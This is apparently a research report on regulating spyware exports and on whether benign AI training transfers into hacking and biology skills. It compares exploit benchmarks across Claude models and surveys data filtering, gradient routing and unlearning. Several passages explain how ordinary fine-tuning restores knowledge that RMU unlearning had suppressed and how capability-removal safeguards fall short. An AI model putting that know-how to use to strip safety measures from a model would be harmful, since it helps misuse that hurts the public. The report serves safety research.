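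Korzak's *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (2025) gives the most useful overall assessment. Export controls used to balance trade against security, but the entry on intrusion software added human rights and the needs of computer defenders. The EU embraced the human rights purpose, while in the United States the defenders' objections overshadowed it for several years. This dispute delayed international progress. The controls would have had limited reach even without the dispute, because they cover a small part of the spyware market, bind only Wassenaar's members and depend on how each member applies them. Korzak adds that nobody can properly judge their effect until governments publish better licensing data.

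That assessment is persuasive. It falls between the campaigners' early hopes and the prediction in *An Umbrella in a Hurricane* (Pyetranker, 2015) that the amendment was "likely doomed to irrelevance". The controls have stopped some sales and supported at least one prosecution, but there is no good evidence that they have made spyware hard for a determined government to buy.

### Drafting errors and shared techniques

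Some of the trouble came from poor drafting. The drafters used phrases such as "communication with" that covered far more than a spyware console, so a bug report could require a licence and the status of authorised updates was in doubt. No principle required either result. The American proposal made the problem worse by removing the usual exemptions. Two years of negotiation led to better wording, which fixed most of these problems.

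Another problem was that no purely technical wording could separate defensive work from abuse. The best proof that a flaw is dangerous is an exploit, and the best test of a network is a realistic attack. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether its author intends to warn the software's maker or sell the code to a secret police force. Limits on encryption strength failed for the same reason.

Members addressed this in 2017 by adding an exemption based on purpose. Whether an explanation of an exploit needs a licence may now depend on whether the sender is reporting a flaw or selling a way to use it. Wassenaar's drafting guidelines discourage controls based on purpose, but the members had no technical parameter that would have distinguished the two cases. The exemption works fairly well because disclosure leaves evidence outside the code: a flaw, a company responsible for the software, and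 a message to that company from the person reporting the flaw. A penetration test has a client whose consent can also be checked, but the members did not write client consent into the list.

Neither problem explains Italy's global licence or Greece's approval of the sale to Madagascar. Wassenaar recommends that members consider human rights when they license conventional weapons, but not when they license dual-use items. The entry made spyware exports subject to licensing but didn't specify when officials should refuse a licence. In 2015, Switzerland adopted its own rule, which requires refusal if there is reason to believe that the recipient will use surveillance equipment for repression.

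### Lessons for controls on AI models

Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for Firefox, which, taken literally, is the "generation" of intrusion software. The words "specially designed" would probably still exclude a general-purpose model from the entry. The entry could more easily cover a program built around the model to carry out attacks, but a seller could supply the general model and leave customers to build that program themselves.

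A rule that restricted any AI model able to write exploits would repeat the 2013 mistake of defining controls too broadly. An exemption for disclosure or for testing with consent would help, provided that someone could check whether a user's claim to it was true. The American consultation of 2015 is also a reason for governments to ask security researchers about a draft before agreeing on it.

Remote access is another problem that spyware and AI share. Some spyware companies let customers use software on the companies' servers without downloading it. Bromley and Brockmann report that states disagree about whether this is an export and, if so, who the exporter is. Hackers for hire avoid the question if they do the work themselves and send the client only the results. Developers of closed AI models also sell access and results, so any state that wants to control those models has to settle a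 question that has been open for years for spyware.

Spyware and AI companies have very different customers, however. Spyware companies sold mostly to governments, under contracts, and an official could ask a ministry or an embassy what a particular police force was likely to do. EU states received 20 applications for intrusion software in 2022. The most advanced AI models also come from a few companies, but they have millions of customers, most of whom are writing letters or fixing ordinary programs, and a licensing office could not examine each one.

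The products also differ. If a government had blocked every sale of FinFisher, no hospital or software company would have lost anything it needed. Blocking a general AI model because it writes exploits would also take away its help with repairing code, unless the developer could offer the repair skill without the exploit skill. In human researchers the two skills go together, because finding out whether a flaw matters usually means trying to exploit it. Experiments can measure how closely they are linked in AI models.

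## How far do AI skills transfer from benign to harmful tasks?

Training an AI model on harmless tasks can give it harmful skills, but how much transfers depends on the skill. Correlations between test scores are the most common but weakest evidence. Training experiments are much more convincing, but nearly all of them measure transfer between harmless tasks. The most direct evidence on hacking comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not deliberately train for computer security.

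### Correlated test scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared 77 models on tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum captured nearly 80 percent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 percent. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, so Ruan and colleagues called it general capability.

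Knowledge that could help with weapons follows the same pattern. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used twelve ordinary benchmarks to give 26 chat models a general score, which captured 71 percent of the variation. The rank correlation between this score and results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous subjects, was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. The paper prints these as negative percentages because it counts ignorance of hazardous subjects as safety. It cites a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing. One of the twelve benchmarks was a medical exam and another includes questions on virology and computer security, which probably raised the correlations with the hazardous subjects a little.

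Studies of newer models agree that scores on different benchmarks rise together but disagree about how closely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, used only benchmarks created since 2023 and found that the first component captured about half of the variation. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks correlated positively. Estimates of the number of underlying factors range from one to three, mostly because researchers sampled different models and tests, according to the *ADELE technical blog*.

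More recent work shows the same pattern in biology and chemistry. *FUSE* (2026) covered 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, and found that chemical and biological knowledge rose within every family, while defences against misuse did not show a common trend across families. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), models with higher capability scores made fewer errors on questions about laboratory protocols, though the capability score included other biology tests.

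### Why correlation does not establish transfer

Scores could correlate this closely even if no skill transferred. A child's height and vocabulary grow together because both depend on age. Similarly, a newer model has usually been trained with more computation and more data on every subject, so its virology and mathematics scores rise together.

Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the two belong to different categories, such as maths and coding. Epoch AI cautions that release dates and training compute affect these figures. For example, one benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

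Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which models would get similar scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at many things together because customers want all of those abilities and developers pay to build them.

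There is weak evidence for the contingent world. In Epoch AI's data, the next component after general capability was higher for models that were good at agentic tasks (long jobs done with software tools) but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

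If a harmful skill takes separate work to produce, a developer could skip that work and keep the model's other skills. If the skill instead comes from general ability, the developer could only prevent it by making the whole model weaker. To find out which case is closer to reality, researchers have to train a model on one subject and test it on another.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

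Most such experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2025) trained models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on one subject at a time, with 3,000 problems for each. It then tested them on all six subjects: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables.

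Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other subjects, but improved little at logic, simulation or tables without training on that subject. The clearest example is the Zebra Puzzle, in which a solver works out the positions of people and things from a list of clues. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all six subjects scored 39.4, while three models of the same size that other researchers had trained mostly on mathematics or science scored 1.0 or less.

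Hard tasks also gained less than easy ones from training on other subjects. Scores on simple programming tests rose readily, but scores on the harder LiveCodeBench rose much less. Transfer could even be negative. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on hard mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its score rose from 15.8 to 21.7 on a mathematics competition but fell from 82.3 to 73.1 on an easy programming test.

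Their explanation is that the model had already been trained on a lot of text about mathematics, programming and science, so further training on almost any subject helped draw out what it had learned. If that is right, security skills should transfer fairly easily, because code, bug reports and descriptions of past attacks are plentiful online, though the experiment did not test this.

Transfer also depends on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open-weight models that were strong at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains had not transferred to other subjects. To find out why, they trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating a larger model's worked solutions.

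| Test (scores in percent) | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Healthcare questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

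The copy trained by reinforcement learning became 11 points better at programming, although its training included no programming problems. The copy that imitated solutions became almost as good at mathematics but worse at programming. Some of the other gains look too large to come from better reasoning alone. For example, the planning score probably started so low partly because the model often failed to answer in the required form before training. A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the transfer to the model learning from its own attempts, whether or not it does so through reinforcement.

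Training on mathematics raised LiveCodeBench scores much more in Huan and colleagues' study than in the other. They used a newer base model, which may have had more programming skill to draw out. Results from one model may therefore not hold for another.

Later experiments confirm that transfer is uneven. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that how much models improved in other subjects varied sharply with the subject they were trained on. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that small models trained on ordinary chat, with a second model scoring their answers, improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as models trained on mathematics. It also found that training with automatically checked answers did less for open-ended conversation. A developer that kept mathematics and code out of this stage of training could therefore still end up with a model better at both.

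### Office work and the habit of finishing

Longer tasks are closer to what a hacker does. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web searches. None of the tasks was software engineering, but the model improved from 20.5 to 26.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, and from 44.9 to 47.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks. The improvement on Terminal-Bench 2 is less surprising, since some of the office tasks used a command line.

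The trained model also ran a formal test of its code in 73 percent of attempts at SWE-Bench Pro, up from 38 percent, and its code changes were much shorter. But the experiment consisted of a single training run, and the model had first imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, so the office work may not explain all of the improvement. The researchers work at Surge AI, which builds training tasks like these.

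In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, three of the same researchers, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), trained a much larger model on 1,700 coding tasks, and it improved on all six outside benchmarks. One of these asks for complete software systems that take many hours to build, unlike anything in the training. The model solved one of its 20 tasks before training and five afterwards. On another benchmark, the model's median failed attempt before training had passed 86 percent of the required tests. On the tasks it newly solved after training, the model stopped dropping requirements and checked its work more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that it had learned "a way of finishing work", since it already had most of the knowledge it needed.

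Those habits should also help an attacker, because writing an exploit takes many small steps and a model that loses track of one will probably fail. Neither study measured this. If the habits do carry over, a developer could hardly leave out the training behind them, because a model that doesn't finish its work is not much use.

### Claude Opus 5

A more direct comparison is between Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for security work at the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill it has at them probably came from general improvement. On the company's index of general capability, which combines dozens of benchmarks, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. If hacking skill depended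 only on general capability, the two models should have been equally good at it.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were about equally good at finding flaws, but they clearly differed in how well they exploited them. The table below includes Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model. Its last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered |
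|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox 147: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

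OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, uses about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. An entry point is a place where a tester can feed a program strange inputs to see whether it breaks. The model has to find a flaw without hints and then exploit it as far as it can. It earns 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next, with three grades in between. Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4 percent of targets, which required only a crash on each.

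The 4 and the 13 are counts of targets, and even Mythos 5 took full control of fewer than 2 percent of the targets it was tested on. Luck could explain part of the difference between such small counts. If the two models were equally skilled, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about one time in twenty.

Given the other tests, luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the Firefox test, the model receives 50 types of crash that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the browser, and has five attempts at each. It has to work out which crashes are useful and build an exploit that copies a secret file. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of the 250 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences, so success would not be enough to take over a real user's computer. Because the test supplies the crashes, partial success is better understood as an early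 stage of exploitation. Anthropic instead interprets the partial successes as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

Opus 5 looks stronger at exploit development when compared with Opus 4.8 than with Mythos 5. Full exploits rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5 on Firefox, and from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. If Anthropic's description of the training is accurate, general improvement was enough to produce this increase, so exploit development also transferred, though less completely than discovery.

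The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found less difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It had an early version of Opus 5 attack simulated company networks. Opus 5 fully took over one network in eight of ten attempts, a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. On a better-defended network, its best attempt got one step further than any earlier model had, though it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. These networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so attacking them may require less original exploit writing than the browser tests do. A criminal who mostly attacks badly maintained networks might get as much help from Opus 5 as from Mythos 5.

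### Other explanations for the gap

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 is not a controlled experiment, because the models differ in more than their security training. Mythos 5 belongs to a different class of model, presumably a larger one, and its size may matter because a larger model can hold more of the obscure detail that exploit writing requires. Equal scores on a general index don't rule this out, because an average over dozens of benchmarks can hide a difference in one kind of knowledge.

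It is also unclear how much security training Mythos 5 had. Anthropic has said it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview, the earlier model in that series, for these skills. If the same was true of Mythos 5, security training cannot explain why it is better than Opus 5.

Opus 5 was not deliberately trained in security, but it may still have had a good deal of accidental training. It learned from public web pages, which include descriptions of flaws and working attacks, and from text that other models produced, which can pass on some of their skill. Ordinary programming practice also teaches many of the same skills, since tracking down a memory error is the first half of an attacker's work. Opus 5 is therefore evidence about leaving out deliberate security training, but it provides little evidence about a model that has never read about hacking. Whether developers could produce such a model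 by filtering the data is a separate question.

The two models may also differ at discovery in ways their scores don't show. Both scored on about 80 percent of OSS-Fuzz targets, and if the remaining targets are nearly impossible, even a better model could not score much higher. Results from a few models that score well below 80 percent can't show where that ceiling is.

Part of the exploitation gap could come from how readily a model stops trying. ExploitBench ran each model with and without a prompt to keep going when it stopped early. The prompt raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 stages, while Mythos 5 averaged 10.80 with the same prompt. Some of Opus 5's failures therefore came from stopping too soon, which a user could correct by telling it to continue. The two models still differed substantially in the number of complete exploits.

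None of these explanations negates the rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, but they make it harder to tell how much further Opus 5 would have improved with targeted training.

### The source of Mythos Preview's skill

Anthropic's researchers attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general gains, while an outside essayist suspected targeted training. The essayist, who called their own argument speculative, said hacking is close to ideal for reinforcement learning because a program can easily check whether an attack worked and there is an enormous supply of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic could also have easily turned suitable test environments from its safety evaluations into training tasks. Mythos Preview had improved most in security, less in coding and even less in most other areas, whereas a bigger model usually improves modestly everywhere.

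Opus 5 weakens the claim that a sharp jump in one skill usually means targeted training. It produced almost six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, apparently without targeted training. Still, the remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which have equal general capability, is roughly what the essayist would have predicted, though we would also expect that gap if the two models differed in size.

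Both accounts assume that Mythos Preview was a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined this separately for discovery and exploitation, and found a clear leap in exploitation. Across about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit building, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

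The evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. Twenty-one organisations with access to Mythos Preview recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much money spent on running them. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than earlier tools.

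Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Part of that advantage came from its skill at exploiting flaws, because a model that can build an exploit can confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Going by Opus 5's scores, a developer might be able to offer most of the skill at finding flaws with less of the skill at exploiting them, but defenders would then have to spend more time checking the model's reports.

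### Biology and chemistry

Opus 5 also matched Mythos 5 on short biology tests. It scored 0.59 on virology questions with images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5, 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and an average of 0.22 for human experts. On a task of designing RNA sequences, its average score was higher than those of three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants. But Anthropic's statement about deliberate training is about cybersecurity, so we can't tell from these results whether its skill in biology came from training on other subjects.

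The two models differed more on a longer project. Anthropic asked each to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, because it kept getting stuck in its own checks. Three runs are not many, but they suggest that good scores on short tasks can overstate how useful a model is for a whole research project.

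Biology and chemistry also depend more on particular facts. Training in reasoning can help a model use the facts it has learned, but it cannot supply a measurement the model has never been given. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, mathematics training raised scores by 11 points in programming and by fewer than 3 on healthcare questions. But scores on science questions rose by 15 points, so the need for facts only partly limits transfer, and it does so least where a problem can be solved by reasoning from widely published knowledge.

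Hacking also differs from biological and chemical design in how quickly a model can get feedback. An exploit is code, so a model can run it and get the result within seconds. This makes exploits easy to practise on, whether developers want to improve hacking or just coding. Testing a biological or chemical design requires making it in a laboratory, which takes time, materials and skilled workers.

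Anthropic used only automated biology tests for Opus 5. It ran no trials of whether people could do more with the model's help, and it acknowledged that automated tests may miss how models perform in real research. A high virology score is a good reason for caution about what a model knows, but it is much weaker evidence that a novice with the model could carry out laboratory work.

These differences make it more promising to try to keep harmful skills out of a model in biology than in hacking. If a developer withholds specialised facts about a pathogen, general training is unlikely to replace them. But a developer that withholds lessons in hacking still has to teach the model to program, and programming skills are useful for hacking.

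## Can a harmful skill be kept out of a model or removed from it?

To produce a model without a particular harmful skill, developers have tried filtering the training data, confining the skill during training to parts of the network that they later delete, and removing the skill from a finished model by unlearning. The first two methods have worked well for biology and medicine in small models. Unlearning has mostly hidden knowledge instead of removing it, and later training has brought it back. Researchers know much less about how well these methods work for hacking, because almost every experiment has tested what models know about a subject, not what they can do with it.

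### Filtering documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the fullest test of filtering, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Its two-stage filter was meant to keep out biology that might help someone make a weapon.

1. A program checked every document against a list of specialised terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the training data, and more than 90 percent passed this way.
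2. A small language model read the remaining documents, estimated how likely each was to be hazardous, and discarded those above a cut-off.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document the word list caught, or 8 to 9 percent of them. The two-stage filter used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to test what the models had learned. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance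 in that format. They showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still scored well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much for anyone who can run 100. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

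A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Although they had not learned the facts in training, they had learned enough ordinary biology to understand the text. This matters less when the source is easy to find, because a person who has the right paper already has most of what the model would add, and more if the model can search thousands of papers and work out which ones fit together.

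A further experiment added false biology to the training data to make the filtered models misinformed, not just ignorant. This didn't help and often raised their scores, perhaps because even wrong biology taught them what such questions tend to look like.

### Filtering single words

Discarding a whole document because of one paragraph wastes the rest of it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology intact. They identified medical tokens with a classifier that used the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The stronger version of the method replaced every medical token with a blank.

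Token filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents filtered instead, the equivalent was about a thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to roughly chance. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's performance in biology and had no measurable effect in other sciences. The token-filtered model often answered health questions with fluent nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

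Rathi and Radford found that filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse questions about the filtered subject, despite the worry that a model ignorant of a subject might not recognize which questions to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model with blanked tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The researchers think this is because a model can easily distinguish material it has been trained on from material it has not.

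But the classifier identifies text about medicine, which is only a proxy for text that makes a model better at medicine. The two largely overlap in medicine but may overlap much less in hacking, where a tutorial on memory management could improve an attacker's skill more than a news story about a data breach. Rathi and Radford note more generally that some influential tokens may pass the filter because nothing marks them as belonging to the subject.

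### Confining a skill to removable parts

Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* had to flag so many documents that fewer than half of those flagged were hazardous. A filter that discards fewer documents will miss more of the hazardous ones. Confinement tolerates some misses because the model trains on everything and the developer deletes the unwanted part at the end.

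A network learns through small corrections to its parameters after each batch of text. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of letting the developer choose which parameters a given batch can change. Shilov and colleagues developed a version of this method.

1. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as that subject, only the reserved parts change.
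3. When it trains on text that definitely belongs to other subjects, the reserved parts are off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
4. Text with no firm label can change the whole network.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parts to zero.

Mislabelled text does less damage than one might expect, because once the reserved parts of the model have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes those parts rather than the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted skill and leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved parts were deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens.

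They then trained a model of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of general knowledge, it knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. Retraining it to an ordinary level of biology took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained with the strictest filter, compared with 50 for a model treated with a leading unlearning method. Their method needed about 5 or 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance.

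*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Its models had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, and the developer could switch each one on or off. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, one training run gave nearly the same results as five runs on differently filtered data. A company could use this to switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

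When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, a model with its modules removed predicted text on those subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. The figure for filtering was 85 percent. Much of predicting any text is knowing grammar and common vocabulary, which the model is supposed to keep, so the 60 percent figure may overstate how much of the skill remained. The measure is also indirect, because predicting the next word of a cybersecurity paper is a very different task from breaking into a computer.

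### Unlearning

Unlearning works on an existing model, so it avoids the expense of training one from the start, which filtering and confinement both require. The WMDP benchmark appeared in 2024 together with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an unlearning method that researchers still compare new methods against. RMU trains the model a little further on hazardous and ordinary text. On hazardous text, it pushes the network's internal activity towards a fixed random pattern, so the model can no longer process the subject coherently. On ordinary text, it keeps the activity close to what it was.

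RMU works very well initially, but ordinary training can reverse most of its effect. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to the open-weight model Qwen3.5. Its WMDP-Bio score fell from 83.2 to 44.1 percent, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge did not change. They then removed the life-science material from an ordinary instruction-following dataset and trained the model on the rest. Its WMDP-Bio score rose back to 78.3 percent.

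The model could hardly have learned that much hazardous biology from text with the biology removed, so most of the knowledge must have been there all along. Other tests also suggest that suppressed knowledge stays in the model. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, cite earlier work that largely reversed RMU's effect, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a different method of suppressing knowledge failed quickly when the model was trained on ordinary encyclopaedia text. Someone who downloads such a model and adapts it for customer service might restore the knowledge without meaning to.

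Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, combines unlearning with confinement. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small subnetworks ("experts"), only a few of which process any given token. REX adds new experts, trains them on the hazardous subject while training the original experts to work without them, and then deletes the new ones. It then applies RMU lightly to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains. The table shows percentage scores on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions before and after the same ordinary training, where random guessing would score 25.

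| Model and subject | Original | RMU, before | RMU, after | REX, before | REX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 27.5 | 40.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 35.7 | 51.2 | 26.3 | 29.8 |
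| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 29.4 | 34.0 |

REX did much better, but the comparison overstates its advantage if the concern is what happens after release. The "after" figures for REX come from training the model with the extra experts still attached, so that they absorbed most of the returning knowledge, and then deleting them. Only the developer can do that. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 with the experts already gone, as an outsider would have to, the biology score rose to 63.0. That is still lower than RMU's 78.3, but much of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the rest of the network.

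When REX removed hazardous biology knowledge, it also removed some that was harmless. Ten biology and health subjects accounted for more than half of the resulting drop in the general knowledge test score, though they make up only 15 percent of the test.

### Concepts that are harmful only in context

These experiments all treat a whole subject as unwanted, but developers often want to remove only its harmful uses. Kale and Harris built the ConceptGuard benchmark to test whether unlearning can do this. It has 2,583 pairs of examples, each with one harmful and one benign use of the same concept. The pairs cover 68 concepts, such as social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). The researchers taught four models both halves of the pairs, then tried to remove the harmful half with four unlearning methods.

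The main score is how helpful the model is on benign questions minus how harmful it is on harmful ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best method, RMU, scored 0.31, compared with 0.62 for a copy that had never seen the harmful half of the data. The crudest method, which trains the model away from the harmful examples while trying to preserve what it learned from the benign ones, made most of the models nearly useless on both kinds of question. RMU improved with size on the Qwen models, reaching 0.53 on the largest, 32-billion-parameter model, so the Llama result may understate how well RMU works on larger models.

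Ordinary refusal training beat every unlearning method on the two models where Kale and Harris tried it, scoring 0.43 on Llama. They point out that the comparison isn't like for like and doesn't show that any capability was removed. But it does suggest that unlearning may be the wrong method for this problem. A model that can explain social engineering to a bank's security staff can also explain it to a fraudster. The benchmark rewards a propensity to help the staff and not the fraudster, which refusal training can instil without removing the capability.

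ConceptGuard leaves out the most dangerous subjects, including bioterrorism, and relies on a language model to judge the answers. Its results concern fraud and disinformation more than weapons.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried to weaken the computer security skills of Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model it released in April 2026, shortly after it had withheld Mythos Preview from the public. In a statement that ITPro quoted, the company wrote that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". A differential reduction lowers one skill, or slows its growth, while the others keep improving.

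Opus 4.7 did improve at other skills. The Decoder reported that it scored 80.6 percent on a test of reasoning about documents, up from 57.1 for Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 73.8, according to Anthropic's launch figures. A successful reduction would produce a flat score like this while other skills improved.

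The result also has several other possible explanations. The earlier figure for Opus 4.6 is uncertain. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Opus 4.6 scored only 67 percent on the same benchmark and Mythos Preview 83 percent. If 67 percent is correct, Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the two models' security skills to be similar. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw, so its scores are weak evidence of whether the attempt affected exploit development, the skill that had made Mythos Preview alarming.

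The launch coverage leaves out the most useful number, the score of an Opus 4.7 trained without the attempt. It also doesn't explain what method Anthropic used or whether the reduction made the model worse at programming. Anthropic's transparency page describes the filtering of training data only as deduplication and classification, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company left out security material, trained against it, or did something else. Anthropic did not claim that the experiment had succeeded and did not rely on it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that the model came with separate systems to block high-risk requests.

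### Facts and skills

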